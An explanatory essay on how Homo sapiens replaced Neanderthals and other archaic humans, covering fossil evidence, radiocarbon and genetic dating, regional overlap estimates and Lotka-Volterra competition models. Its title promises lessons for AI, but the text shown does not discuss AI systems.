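# How Homo sapiens replaced Neanderthals and other archaic humans, and what this implies about AI

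## The human groups of the last 300,000 years and how they are studied

For most of the last 300,000 years, several kinds of human lived on Earth at the same time. The last Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, and only *Homo sapiens* remains today. Researchers still disagree about why the others died out.

A *hominin* is any member of the human lineage since it split from the chimpanzee lineage. *Modern humans* are *Homo sapiens*, including early members of the species, and *archaic humans* are the other members of the genus *Homo* alive in the last 300,000 years. *Replacement* means the outcome in which modern humans live where archaic humans used to, whatever the cause. The term applies whether the archaic inhabitants died out before anyone else arrived or newcomers killed them.

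### The groups

Neanderthals are the best known of the archaic humans, largely because archaeologists have been digging in Europe for a century and a half. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) dates their presence in Europe and western Asia from about 430,000 to about 40,000 years ago. Some ranged as far east as the Altai Mountains of southern Siberia. They had a bulky trunk and short forearms and lower legs, which presumably helped them keep warm. Late Neanderthal brains measured between 1,200 and 1,750 cm³, according to the Natural History Museum's *Who were the Neanderthals?*. Modern human brains average about 1,400 cm³, according to the magazine Discover Wildlife. The difference is smaller than it looks, since Neanderthals had heavier bodies and the modern humans of 30,000 years ago also had larger brains than people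 have now.

Denisovans were the Neanderthals' closest relatives and lived mostly to the east of them. Nobody knew of them until 2010, when Svante Pääbo's team sequenced DNA from a finger bone found in Denisova Cave in the Altai. *Svante Pääbo, reader of the Neanderthal genome* (2022) reports that the bone came from a group that split from the Neanderthals after their shared lineage had split from that of modern humans. Denisovan DNA also makes up roughly 4.8% of the genomes of living Melanesians, so Denisovans had probably lived far beyond Siberia. Few of their bones have been found. Besides the finger, Vernimmen (2026), in *Researchers Discover Rare Denisovan Bones in a Cave in China*, lists a rib, a few teeth, two jaw fragments and a skull from Harbin in northeastern China that researchers identified as Denisovan in 2025. In September 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced five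 more remains from Bianfu Cave in Yunnan, including the first forearm bone. With so few bones from below the neck, the Denisovan build is still almost unknown there. A skull from Xujiayao in northern China has a capacity of 1,700 cm³, so if it is Denisovan, their brains were large.

Two small-bodied species lived on islands in Southeast Asia. *Homo floresiensis*, on Flores in Indonesia, stood little more than a metre tall and had a brain of around 400 cm³, about the size of a chimpanzee's. Excavators have found one fairly complete skeleton and parts of several others. *Homo luzonensis*, on Luzon in the Philippines, was also small, but the remains its discoverers described in 2019 were teeth and a few hand, foot and leg bones. Without a skull, they could not measure its brain size. Khan (2024), in *All together now*, dates the last traces of both species to about 50,000 years ago.

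*Homo erectus* is a far older species that had reached Asia well over a million years ago. Its last known population lived on Java, where researchers have found skullcaps and two shin bones from people about as tall as we are, with brains of roughly 1,000 to 1,250 cm³. Khan dates their disappearance to about 120,000 years ago. If that is right, the final expansion of modern humans out of Africa, some 50,000 years ago, came far too late to have displaced them.

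Modern humans evolved in Africa. Khan dates the earliest fossils of the lineage, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, to 300,000 years ago, and the earliest skull with no archaic features, from Omo Kibish in Ethiopia, to 233,000 years ago. Every securely dated *Homo sapiens* fossil older than 90,000 years comes from Africa or the gateway to Asia, according to *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (2026). Modern humans had a lighter build than Neanderthals and a higher, rounder skull. The list of human groups is probably incomplete. Live Science's *Scientists discover 2 new 'ghost' lineages that contributed DNA to modern humans* (2026) reports two more from which we inherited DNA.

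### How the lineages split, and why "species" is a loose word

The Harvard geneticist David Reich (2026), in *A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neandertal origins*, cites estimates that the ancestors of modern humans separated from the shared ancestors of Neanderthals and Denisovans between 825,000 and 694,000 years ago. Neanderthals and Denisovans then separated from each other between 585,000 and 504,000 years ago. Other estimates put the first split as late as 550,000 years ago.

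The lineages of Neanderthals and modern humans met again after they split. Their mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, and their Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, both trace back to shared ancestors who lived less than 500,000 years ago, too recently for the lineages to have stayed apart. The usual explanation is that people of the modern human lineage interbred with early Neanderthals 300,000 to 200,000 years ago, contributing about 5% of the Neanderthals' nuclear genome and eventually all of their mitochondrial DNA and Y chromosomes. Reich suggests that Neanderthals began as an expanding population from the modern human side that took in so many local people that little of its original DNA survived. His computer simulation shows that this could have happened, and he doesn't claim that it shows more. The modern human lineage may also be mixed. *A structured coalescent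 model reveals deep ancestral structure* (2025) infers that the ancestors of all living people belonged to two populations that separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago, with the smaller one contributing about 20% of the ancestry.

*Introgression* is the lasting transfer of DNA from one population to another through interbreeding. Most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa inherited about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Neanderthals and Denisovans also interbred. A bone found in Denisova Cave came from a child with a Neanderthal mother and a Denisovan father.

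Textbooks define a species as a group whose members breed with each other and not with outsiders. All of these people would belong to one species by that definition, but biologists do not apply it strictly to other animals. In the lecture *Homo sapiens Meets Neanderthals* (2026), the palaeoanthropologist Jean-Jacques Hublin points to polar and brown bears, which have exchanged DNA, and to East African baboons that interbreed where their ranges meet and yet stay separate. He suspects that a similar barrier kept Neanderthals and modern humans apart. He also stresses how different the two looked. Chimpanzees and bonobos separated about 1.5 million years ago, yet few people could tell their skulls apart, whereas Hublin thinks a seven-year-old could tell a Neanderthal face from ours. Deciding whether the groups were separate species would not tell us how often they interbred or how well the children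 fared, which are the questions that matter for the replacement.

### Tools as stand-ins for their makers

Human bones are rare at sites of this age and stone tools are common, so archaeologists have long used tools to infer who lived where. In Europe they link the Mousterian, a tradition of flakes and hand axes, to Neanderthals, and the Aurignacian, with its small standardised blades and points, to modern humans.

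Identifying people by their stone tools has badly misled archaeologists at least once. They generally attributed several short-lived local traditions between the Mousterian and the Aurignacian to late Neanderthals. According to Hublin, Stefano Benazzi then identified two children's teeth from a site of one such tradition, the Uluzzian of southern Italy, as modern human in 2011. Bone fragments from Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria and Ranis in Germany later linked two more of these traditions to modern humans. Only the Châtelperronian of France and northern Spain is still associated with Neanderthal remains, and its makers are disputed too, because a piece of a baby's pelvis linked to it looks modern. In the Near East, the two groups made nearly identical tools, so tools alone cannot show who made them. Reassigning a layer from late Neanderthals to early modern humans also changes the dates for both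 groups.

### Dating

Radiocarbon dating uses carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that living things take in until they die. Half of what remains decays every 5,730 years. After 50,000 years only about 0.2% is left, and the method reaches its limit. Near that limit, even a trace of contamination causes large errors. If 1% of the carbon in a sample from a 50,000-year-old bone is modern, the bone will appear to be about 36,000 years old, an error as large as the whole period in dispute. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues screened Neanderthal remains with radiocarbon dates from 52,480 down to 36,150 years, and they warn that modern carbon may have made some of the youngest look too young.

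For older material, and as a check, researchers use two other methods. Trapped-charge dating works on mineral grains or tooth enamel. Natural radiation in the ground knocks electrons into flaws in the crystal, where they collect at a steady rate. Sunlight empties the flaws in a grain of sand, so researchers can use the charge in a buried grain and the yearly dose of radiation to calculate how long ago it was last exposed to sunlight. Uranium dating works because uranium dissolves in water and thorium does not. A stalagmite or a crust on a cave wall therefore forms with uranium and almost no thorium. Thorium then builds up as the uranium decays, and researchers can use it to measure ages up to about half a million years. Bones and teeth are harder to date this way because they absorb uranium after burial, often at an unknown rate.

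These methods often date the sediment or the crust rather than the human bone, so researchers have to argue that the bone belongs with it. Sites with long sequences of layers are valuable for this reason. Denisova Cave is the only site known to have housed Denisovans, Neanderthals and modern humans, as Jacobs, Zavala and colleagues (2025) note in *Pleistocene chronology and history of hominins and fauna at Denisova Cave*.

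### DNA and proteins

Old bones contain little of their owner's DNA. *Who is H. sapiens really, and how do we know?* (2011) reports that 95 to 99% of the DNA in the first Neanderthal samples came from bacteria and that the human fragments were very short. People who handle the bones also contaminate them with their own DNA. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that 0.4% to 90.3% of the human DNA in their samples came from present-day people, depending on the sample. To exclude this modern DNA, they kept only fragments with a kind of damage that occurs over time, in which cytosine, one of the four DNA letters, decays so that sequencing machines misread it. Geneticists describe the quality of a genome by its *coverage*, the average number of times they have read each position. The first Denisovan genome had a coverage of 1.9, while the best Neanderthal genomes now exceed 20.

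A genome can also show roughly when someone lived. Mutations build up over generations, so a person who died long ago has fewer of them than a living person. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* (Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to date Neanderthals to within about 10,000 years either side. That is precise enough to put the Altai finds in order, but too coarse for the final few thousand years of Neanderthal life. Genetic dates can also conflict with other evidence. A Neanderthal tooth from Couvin in Belgium lay among animal bones with radiocarbon dates of 49,660 to 44,170 years, but its mitochondrial DNA alone suggests an age of more than 100,000 years. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues doubt that the tooth slipped in from an older layer, and the conflict remains unresolved.

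Geneticists can date interbreeding more precisely. A child inherits whole chromosomes from a Neanderthal parent, and the stretches of Neanderthal DNA get shorter with each later generation, so long stretches mean a recent Neanderthal ancestor.

Proteins last longer than DNA. The cheapest way to study them, ZooMS, is to extract collagen from a scrap of bone, cut it with an enzyme and weigh the pieces, whose masses differ between kinds of animal. Hublin's teams used it on thousands of unrecognisable fragments from Bacho Kiro and Ranis to find the few that were human, which they could then date and test for DNA.

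To tell one human group from another, researchers must read the protein's sequence, and the evidence from sequences is limited. *Xujiayao Denisovan Fossils* (2026), a post on the site Anthropology.net, examines the case for assigning the large Xujiayao skull to the Denisovans. Song Xing and colleagues recovered 18 ancient proteins from two bones at the site, but the assignment depends mainly on one position in one collagen chain, where Denisovans have the amino acid lysine and Neanderthals and modern humans have arginine. A single variant can mislead because the same change can arise independently in separate populations, as the anthropologist John Hawks told Lewis (2026) when discussing proteins from *Homo erectus* teeth.

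### Effective population size and head counts

Many claims about Neanderthal numbers come from genomes, which are used to estimate *effective population size* rather than a head count. This is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one. An idealised population of *N* people loses a fraction 1/(2*N*) of its variation each generation. Over a thousand generations, 10,000 people would lose about 5% and 1,000 people about 39%.

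Real populations nearly always have an effective size below their head count, because some people have many children and others none, and because even brief population crashes lower effective size sharply. A population that numbers 10,000 for nine generations and 100 for one has an effective size of about 900 over the ten generations. Northern elephant seals are an extreme case. Hunters nearly wiped them out in the nineteenth century, and *Genomics of post-bottleneck recovery in the northern elephant seal* puts their present effective size at about 100, although the ratio of effective size to head count it reports implies more than 200,000 living animals.

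Researchers have to assume a ratio to convert an effective size into a number of people. *Genetic Evidence of Geographical Groups among Neanderthals* (2009) assumes the effective size is half the number of people, while the elephant seal paper uses a tenth, which it treats as typical of wildlife. An effective size of 3,000 would mean 6,000 people under the first assumption and 30,000 under the second. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) collects estimates of the whole Neanderthal population that range from 5,000 to 150,000. The comparison with modern humans is more reliable than any of these totals. Massilani and colleagues found that an individual's two copies of the genome differ at 1.2 to 1.7 of every 10,000 positions in two Altai Neanderthals, and at 6 to 8 in early modern humans.

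### Three questions and six explanations

Accounts of the replacement often conflate three questions: whether modern humans caused the archaic humans to disappear, if so, how, and what advantage, if any, modern humans had.

The first question is still open. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (2019) presents models that leave out modern humans and finds that small numbers alone might have caused the Neanderthals' extinction. Shara Bailey, a biological anthropologist, disagrees. In Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* (2026), she points out that Neanderthals had survived earlier hardships and went extinct only under the added pressure of *Homo sapiens*. Even if she is right, the mechanism is still unknown, since newcomers can take the residents' game, kill them or interbreed with them. Her point also doesn't establish that modern humans had an advantage,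 because a large enough stream of migrants could swamp a small population without being better at anything. Anyone who uses the case as a precedent for AI has to know which of the three questions the evidence answers.

Six explanations dominate the debate, and several of them could be true together:

- Modern humans were more numerous and used up the food and land that both groups needed.
- Modern humans thought, planned or spoke better, and this made them better at getting a living.
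- Modern humans kept up contacts over wider areas, so that useful skills spread, survived and accumulated.
- Changes of climate and the hazards of small, scattered populations wore the Neanderthals down, with or without newcomers.
- Modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals by interbreeding until no separate group was left.
- Modern humans killed the Neanderthals, or infected them with diseases to which they had no resistance.

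## When Neanderthals disappeared and how long modern humans overlapped with them

Neanderthals had disappeared from nearly all of Europe by about 40,000 years ago. Modern humans had reached Bulgaria and Germany 5,000 to 7,000 years before that, so both groups lived in Europe for thousands of years. It is much less certain that they ever lived in the same valley at the same time, and in some regions Neanderthals seem to have left before modern humans arrived. The long overlap rules out a quick rout across the continent, and competition with modern humans for game cannot explain why Neanderthals disappeared from regions they had already left.

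The timetable is also fairly new. Twenty years ago many archaeologists accepted that Neanderthals had lived in Belgium until about 37,000 years ago and in Gibraltar for several thousand years longer. Most of these late dates turned out to be wrong.

### Why the older dates were too young

Laboratories calculate a sample's radiocarbon age as −8,033 × ln *F*, where *F* is its measured carbon-14 content as a share of that in modern carbon. The constant 8,033 comes from a carbon-14 half-life of 5,568 years, the figure given in the University of Oxford's *Neanderthals and modern humans 'overlapped' in Europe for up to 5,400 years* (2014). A half-life of 5,730 years is more accurate, but laboratories keep the old value by convention and correct for it when they convert radiocarbon years into calendar years.

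The formula shows why 1% of modern carbon makes a 50,000-year-old bone appear about 14,000 years younger. At 50,000 radiocarbon years, *F* is 0.00198. The contamination raises it to 0.99 × 0.00198 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01196, which corresponds to about 35,600 years. Five-sixths of the carbon-14 in the sample then comes from the contamination. Even 0.1% of modern carbon would take more than 3,000 years off the measured age. In a 10,000-year-old bone, 1% of modern carbon changes the measured age by only 200 years.

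Large errors from contamination also almost always make a bone look too young. If the stray carbon is so old that it has no carbon-14 left, 1% of it makes the bone look only 80 years too old. So anyone who searched for the last Neanderthals among the youngest dates was likely to pick the most contaminated bones.

Chemists have two main ways to clean a bone sample before dating it. In ultrafiltration, they dissolve the collagen and pass it through a very fine filter, which keeps the long protein chains and lets smaller molecules through, including many contaminants from the soil. This doesn't work well when a contaminant has bonded to the collagen. In the stricter method, they break the collagen down into its amino acids, separate these and date only hydroxyproline, which is found almost only in mammalian collagen. Nalawade-Chavan, McCullagh and Hedges (2014), in *New Hydroxyproline Radiocarbon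 Dates from Sungir, Russia*, report the results of using this method on a group of modern human burials. Earlier dates for the burials had ranged from 19,160 to 28,800 radiocarbon years, although the graves looked close in age. Hydroxyproline from two of the skeletons gave dates of about 30,000 radiocarbon years.

Radiocarbon dates from Spy Cave in Belgium show how much a result can depend on how the bone is cleaned. Devièse, Abrams and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating the timing of Neanderthal disappearance in Northwest Europe*, used hydroxyproline to redate Neanderthal bones from Spy that had supported the case for late survival. A vertebra went from 36,250 to 41,600 radiocarbon years, and a child's tooth from about 33,700 to 41,700. A shoulder blade, which earlier measurements had put at 23,880, 24,730 and 31,810 radiocarbon years, still dated to only 33,700 with hydroxyproline.

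The team suspected that glue had contaminated the shoulder blade. Nineteenth-century excavators often hardened bones with glue boiled from animal remains. This glue is collagen, so it contains the same hydroxyproline as the bone. The team found no ancient human DNA in the shoulder blade, but about a tenth of the mitochondrial fragments came from cattle or their relatives and showed little of the damage that builds up with age. They therefore discarded the date. If the shoulder blade was really as old as the vertebra, glue supplying about 1% of the carbon would explain the error.

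Using bones from Engis and Fonds-de-Forêt as well, Devièse and colleagues concluded that Neanderthals disappeared from Belgium between 44,200 and 40,600 years ago. The previous estimate for Spy had been 41,210 to 37,830. The archaeologist Philip Van Peer contested their conclusions in *The stratigraphic context of Spy Cave* (2021), and the team answered in *Reply to Van Peer* (2021) that he may have misunderstood the cave's layers. Strict cleaning also makes dates less precise. The new date for the vertebra has a margin of 2,400 years either way, compared with 500 for the old one.

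### The end date and the arrival date

In 2014 Higham, Douka and colleagues published 196 radiocarbon dates from 40 sites between Russia and Spain in *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance*. For each site, they combined the dates with the order of the layers, since a lower layer should be older than the one above it, and calculated when the Mousterian ended there. They then estimated that it ended across Europe between 41,030 and 39,260 years ago, with a probability of 95.4%. The range hardly changed when they assumed that Neanderthals also made the Châtelperronian tools, so the dispute over who made those tools makes almost no difference to the date of the last Neanderthals.

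Higham and colleagues estimated the overlap by comparing this end date with the start of the Uluzzian at Grotta del Cavallo in southern Italy, where modern humans seem to have arrived between 45,000 and 43,000 years ago. They got an overlap of 2,600 to 5,400 years. This estimate relies on a single site for the arrival date, and *Neandertal Demise*, a review from the same year, acknowledges that some archaeologists reject the Cavallo dates.

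That objection matters less now because older evidence has been found elsewhere. *Back to the future* recounts how researchers directly dated four modern human bones from one layer at Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria. The people there arrived perhaps 47,000 years ago. At Ranis in central Germany, excavators found modern human bones about 45,000 years old, and the oldest may date from 47,500 years ago. Some archaeologists had thought that the supposedly late Neanderthals of Spy made a northern tool tradition also found in that cave. Redating those Neanderthals weakened the idea, as did finding the same tradition with modern humans at Ranis.

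These early groups left no visible trace in the DNA of living Europeans. Lasting settlement seems to have begun with the Aurignacian, about 42,000 years ago. Neanderthals were gone only about 2,000 years later, but some 7,000 years after modern humans first arrived, so an explanation that depends on the first arrival has to account for a much longer delay.

The conversion of radiocarbon ages into calendar years has also changed. The amount of carbon-14 in the air varied in the past, so researchers use a calibration curve built from samples of known age. The version released in 2020 corrected a distortion between 48,000 and 40,000 years ago, when the Earth's magnetic field weakened and much more carbon-14 formed in the atmosphere. Radiocarbon ages from this period span almost twice as many years as really passed, so two bones 1,000 radiocarbon years apart may be little more than 500 calendar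 years apart. The changeover was therefore probably somewhat faster and slightly earlier than it looked in 2014.

Recent work gives little reason to move the end date later. *Buca della Iena and Grotta del Capriolo*, a 2025 study of two caves in central Italy, dates late Italian Mousterian sites generally to between 45,000 and 42,000 years ago. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* reports that researchers have revised supposedly late layers at Gruta da Oliveira in Portugal to older dates. In Bossoms Mesa and colleagues' 2026 study of Belgian and French Neanderthals, the best-preserved genome came from an individual who lived at Goyet, Belgium, about 45,000 years ago.

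### Overlap across a continent and overlap in a valley

During a 5,000-year overlap across Europe, Neanderthals and modern humans could have been in daily contact, or Neanderthals could equally have died out in Italy while others a thousand kilometres away never met a modern human. Tom Higham and colleagues found little or no sign at any site of alternating Neanderthal and modern human layers, which they would expect if the groups had taken turns in the same cave. "They lived in Europe at the same time," Higham told Time, in *Humans and Neanderthals Were Actually Neighbors*, "although they were spatially separated."

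The best-studied region is France and northern Spain. Because nobody is likely to find the very first or last camp of any group, Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022), in *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap*, estimated when each group arrived or disappeared. Conservation scientists developed optimal linear estimation to work out when a species died out from past sightings. The method uses the gaps between about ten of the latest dates to estimate how much longer a group lasted. If the dates are close together and then stop, the group probably disappeared soon afterwards, but if they thin out gradually, it probably survived for some time after its latest known remains. The same method, applied in reverse to the earliest dates, estimates when a group arrived.

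If the Protoaurignacian, the first phase of the Aurignacian, marks the arrival of modern humans, they arrived about 42,650 to 42,270 years ago. Directly dated Neanderthal bones from France and Belgium put the Neanderthals' disappearance between 40,870 and 40,460 years ago. The Châtelperronian tool tradition ended about 39,800 years ago. The overlap is thus 1,400 to 2,200 years based on the bones and 2,400 to 2,900 years based on the tools. The groups may still have lived apart, since the oldest Protoaurignacian sites lie near the Pyrenees and the Châtelperronian sites of the same age lie farther north. In every cave that has both traditions, the Protoaurignacian lies above the Châtelperronian.

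The shorter estimate of the overlap could easily change. Five of the ten Neanderthal bones, all Belgian, have hydroxyproline dates, which rely on stricter cleaning than ultrafiltration to remove contamination. The four French bones, now among the youngest in Europe, have only ultrafiltered dates, and Djakovic and colleagues accept that stricter cleaning may change them. It made the dates at Spy several thousand years older, and a much smaller shift in the French dates would eliminate a 1,400-year overlap.

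Elsewhere, the length of the overlap varied a lot by region. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* compares regional tool traditions and finds at least 3,300 years of overlap on the upper Danube but hardly any in northern Europe. *Ecosystem productivity affected the spatiotemporal disappearance of Neanderthals in Iberia* finds at least 400 years of overlap in one of Spain's Mediterranean climate zones and none in the Atlantic north or the cooler uplands.

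The regional dates don't settle whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals out. If they did, Neanderthals should have vanished first where modern humans arrived first. That is roughly what happened in France, where modern humans arrived and Neanderthals disappeared earlier around the Rhône and the Ligurian coast than in Aquitaine, farther west. But in Italy, modern humans appeared first on the Mediterranean side, where the Mousterian lasted longest.

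Generations are easier to picture than millennia. The table assumes 28 years to a generation.

| Area and starting point | Overlap in years | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, from a possible early visit to Grotte Mandrin in France | up to 14,000 | up to 500 |
| Europe, from Bacho Kiro | about 7,000 | about 250 |
| Europe, from the Uluzzian | 2,600–5,400 | 93–193 |
| Upper Danube | at least 3,300 | at least 118 |
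| France and northern Spain | 1,400–2,900 | 50–104 |
| One Mediterranean zone of Spain | at least 400 | at least 14 |
| Northern Europe | hardly any | hardly any |

Nature Asia's *Genetics* (2026), a press release on the Bossoms Mesa study, also gives the largest figure: the late Belgian and French Neanderthals probably overlapped with modern humans for up to 500 generations. This figure is for the whole continent, so the people of the Meuse valley didn't necessarily have modern human neighbours for 14,000 years.

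Over such periods, even a very small disadvantage could lead to extinction. A population of 10,000 Neanderthals that shrank by 9% each generation would be gone in 100 generations. This would happen if the average couple raised 1.82 children to adulthood instead of two, a shortfall that nobody living at the time would have noticed. For extinction over 200 generations, the figure is 1.91. The dates are also compatible with sudden local disasters, but such disasters aren't needed to explain them.

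Radiocarbon dating cannot show whether two groups ever met. The Neanderthal from Saint-Césaire in western France died between 42,206 and 39,960 years ago, a range of about 80 generations. Modern humans could have camped nearby in the same decade or a thousand years later, and the dates would look the same. Interbreeding proves that Neanderthals and modern humans met somewhere, but the late Neanderthals of Belgium and France had no detectable modern human ancestry.

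### Who made the Châtelperronian

The Châtelperronian matters more for these regional estimates than for the end date. It includes blades, bone tools and personal ornaments, which archaeologists long regarded as typical of modern humans. But excavators found Neanderthal remains in Châtelperronian layers at two French sites, Saint-Césaire and Grotte du Renne. In 2022 Djakovic and colleagues considered Neanderthals the most likely makers, because no other human remains had come from such layers. The piece of a baby's pelvis that resembles a modern human's has since weakened that argument.

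The main objection is that bones and tools can end up together by accident. People dig hearths and level floors, and sediment slides, so Neanderthal bones from a Mousterian layer could have moved up into the one above. The direct dates are some evidence against this, because bones from an older layer should be older. The bones from both sites date to roughly 42,000 to 40,000 years ago, well within the Châtelperronian, which began about 45,000 years ago. But these are among the French bones that nobody has redated with hydroxyproline, so the argument depends on the accuracy of their ultrafiltration dates.

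Higham and colleagues also suggested that modern humans may have made both the Châtelperronian and the Uluzzian, because the two began at about the same time. The timing could also mean that Neanderthals borrowed ideas from newcomers. If so, the first ideas didn't come from the makers of the Protoaurignacian, which began some 2,000 years after the Châtelperronian. Those makers could still have influenced the later stages of the Châtelperronian, when small retouched blades appear.

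If modern humans made the Châtelperronian, their overlap with Neanderthals would be longer in France but would disappear in Cantabria, on Spain's northern coast. *Chronological reassessment of the Middle to Upper Paleolithic transition* uses 46 new radiocarbon dates from 13 Cantabrian sites to put the end of the Mousterian there between 47,900 and 45,100 years ago. The Châtelperronian followed between 42,600 and 41,500 years ago, after a gap of at least 2,500 years, and overlapped with the early Aurignacian. If Neanderthals made it, they returned to Cantabria and lived there at the same time as modern humans. Otherwise, they had left long before modern humans replaced them. In France, modern human makers would have been present from about 45,000 years ago, some 4,000 years before the last directly dated Neanderthals.

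As of late 2025, *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* still treats the question as unresolved. The paper assigns the Spanish sites to Neanderthals in its computer model and reports that leaving those sites out didn't change the main results.

### Did Neanderthals survive longer in southern Iberia?

The strongest challenge to an end date of 40,000 years ago comes from Gorham's Cave in Gibraltar. Clive Finlayson's team reported Mousterian tools there with charcoal as young as 28,000 radiocarbon years, or roughly 32,000 calendar years. *Streams as Entanglement of Nature and Culture* cites several publications that question these dates. Higham and colleagues could not reproduce any of the late dates from southern Iberia, but they left open how long Neanderthals survived there.

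Wood, Barroso-Ruiz and colleagues had already reviewed the evidence from southern Iberia in *Radiocarbon dating casts doubt on the late chronology of the Middle to Upper Paleolithic transition in southern Iberia* (2013). Two-thirds of the dates came from radiocarbon, but collagen survives poorly in warm ground, which leaves little of the original carbon to measure. They advised treating such dates as wrong unless the laboratory had cleaned the samples rigorously. They concluded that only one possible late site remained, Cueva Antón in Murcia.

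Its excavator, João Zilhão, thinks it is genuine. Zilhão, Anesin and colleagues (2017), in *Precise dating of the Middle-to-Upper Paleolithic transition in Murcia (Spain)*, argue that the cave's last Mousterian layer is no more than 37,100 years old. At La Boja, a rock shelter less than two kilometres away, the earliest Aurignacian is at least 36,500 years old. If so, Neanderthals gave way to modern humans there about 37,000 years ago, at least 3,000 years later than in the rest of Europe. Zilhão calls this pattern the "Ebro Frontier", after the river basin in north-eastern Spain that he believes kept the groups apart.

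Contamination is a weaker objection here than at Gorham's Cave, because the laboratory used a strict cleaning method for charcoal and the sequence at La Boja is in good order. The bigger doubt is about who lived at Cueva Antón. The case for Neanderthals there depends on classifying the stone tools of one layer as Mousterian, and archaeologists have been wrong before about who made a set of tools. The evidence also comes from only one cave. *Ecosystem productivity affected the spatiotemporal disappearance of Neanderthals in Iberia* does put the end of the Mousterian in the warmest part of the south as late as 35,430 to 32,870 years ago, but it uses optimal linear estimation, which extrapolates from the youngest dates, so a few bad dates would be enough to produce the result.

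If Zilhão is right, modern humans lived north of the Ebro for more than 100 generations without displacing the Neanderthals to the south. That would be hard to reconcile with modern humans having a large, general advantage, unless the environment south of the river kept them out. Finds from Lapa do Picareiro, a Portuguese cave far to the south-west of the Ebro, could show that no such frontier existed. Its excavators report Aurignacian tools there from between 41,100 and 38,100 years ago. Zilhão disputes this, and the evidence is weak. The excavators found fewer than 50 stone tools, and the early dates come from beneath the tools or from the bottom edge of their layer, so the tools could be younger.

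## The case for greater numbers and competition for food

Losing food to neighbours is a common reason for couples to raise slightly too few children to maintain their population. Archaeologists who think numbers decided the outcome argue that modern humans didn't have to be cleverer than Neanderthals to replace them, because modern humans hunted the same horses, reindeer and bison and there were more of them. A Neanderthal group whose modern human neighbours took a quarter of the game would have gone hungry more often in late winter, lost more infants and recovered more slowly after a bad decade, even if the two groups never fought or met.

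This explanation is consistent with a long overlap between the two groups, and it makes no assumptions about Neanderthal minds, which archaeologists can only infer from what people left behind. It can be right only if both groups depended largely on the same food and modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals where they competed for it.

### The competition equations

Ecologists describe this kind of competition with a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s and 1930s. If *N* is the number of Neanderthals and *S* the number of modern humans, then:

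*dN/dt* = *rN*(1 − (*N* + *aS*)/*K*)

*dS/dt* = *qS*(1 − (*S* + *bN*)/*L*)

The left side of each equation is how fast a population grows or shrinks. The rates *r* and *q* are how fast each group grows when food is plentiful. *K* and *L* are the *carrying capacities*, the largest numbers of Neanderthals and of modern humans that the area could feed, given how each group lived. The number *a* measures how much one modern human reduces the Neanderthals' food supply, compared with one extra Neanderthal. It is 1 if they eat the same things in the same amounts and 0 if their diets don't overlap. The number *b* measures in the same way how much one Neanderthal reduces the modern humans' food supply.

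When modern humans have filled the area, so that *S* equals *L*, and only a few Neanderthals remain, the bracket in the first equation is about 1 − *aL*/*K*. If *aL* is greater than *K*, the bracket is negative and the number of Neanderthals falls. If *L* is greater than *bK*, a few modern humans can increase even in an area full of Neanderthals. When both conditions hold, Neanderthals die out whatever the starting numbers, which ecologists call *competitive exclusion*. The growth rates do not appear in either condition, so they affect only how long this takes.

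In this example, an area could feed 10,000 Neanderthals, and *a* and *b* are both 0.8. The table shows the size at which each population settles for different modern human carrying capacities.

| Modern human carrying capacity | Neanderthals in the end | Modern humans in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,556 | 5,556 |
| 11,000 | 3,333 | 8,333 |
| 12,000 | 1,111 | 11,111 |
| 12,500 | 0 | 12,500 |
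| 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

With equal capacities, the two groups coexist because each person competes more with their own group than with the other. But the Neanderthals lose 44% of their original number, which leaves them more exposed to extinction by chance. If modern humans have twice the capacity, 20,000 of them use as much of the Neanderthals' food as 16,000 Neanderthals would, in an area that can feed only 10,000. The last Neanderthals then decline in number at 60% of the rate at which they could have grown on empty land. If they could have grown by 1% a year, their number would halve about every 115 years.

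When *a* is 0.8, modern humans need a capacity only 25% higher than the Neanderthals' to exclude them, far less than double. A capacity 10% higher leaves two and a half times as many modern humans as Neanderthals. But the threshold for exclusion depends heavily on diet. If *a* were 0.5, modern humans would need more than twice the Neanderthals' capacity.

The equations do not explain why the same land would feed more modern humans than Neanderthals. Better tools, a broader diet or skills accumulated over generations could each have raised the number, but any of these would be an advantage over Neanderthals. An explanation based on numbers alone therefore needs another source of extra people, most obviously migration from Africa.

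### How small an advantage is enough

A steady difference in growth rates has large effects over such long periods. If modern humans went from one for every 100 Neanderthals to 100 for every one, the ratio changed by a factor of 10,000. That would take about 9,200 years if the modern human growth rate was 0.1 percentage points a year higher, and about 3,100 years if it was 0.3 points higher (the natural logarithm of 10,000, which is 9.21, divided by the yearly difference). With a generation of 28 years, a difference of 0.1 points means that for every two children a Neanderthal couple raised to adulthood, a modern human couple raised 2.06. For 0.3 points, the figure is 2.18.

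In *The demographic modelling of Neanderthal extinction* (1989), Ezra Zubrow used tables of the chance of dying at each age to calculate that Neanderthal mortality only about 2% higher than that of modern humans could have led to extinction in roughly 30 generations, or 1,000 years. Simple compounding produces extinction this quickly only if the 2% is a yearly loss. A population that shrank by 2% each generation would still be at 55% of its original size after 30 generations.

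The dates also limit how small the advantage could have been. If modern humans' advance began at Bacho Kiro, it lasted about 7,000 years, and a difference in growth rate of 0.13% a year would have been enough. But the people of Bacho Kiro left no visible trace in later Europeans. If the lasting advance began with the Aurignacian, about 2,000 years before the last Neanderthals, the same change in the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals would have required a difference of 0.46% a year. Modern human couples would then have raised nearly 2.3 children for every two in a Neanderthal family, which is still a modest difference, though people might have noticed it within a lifetime or two. If the first wave of migrants was larger, a smaller difference would have been enough.

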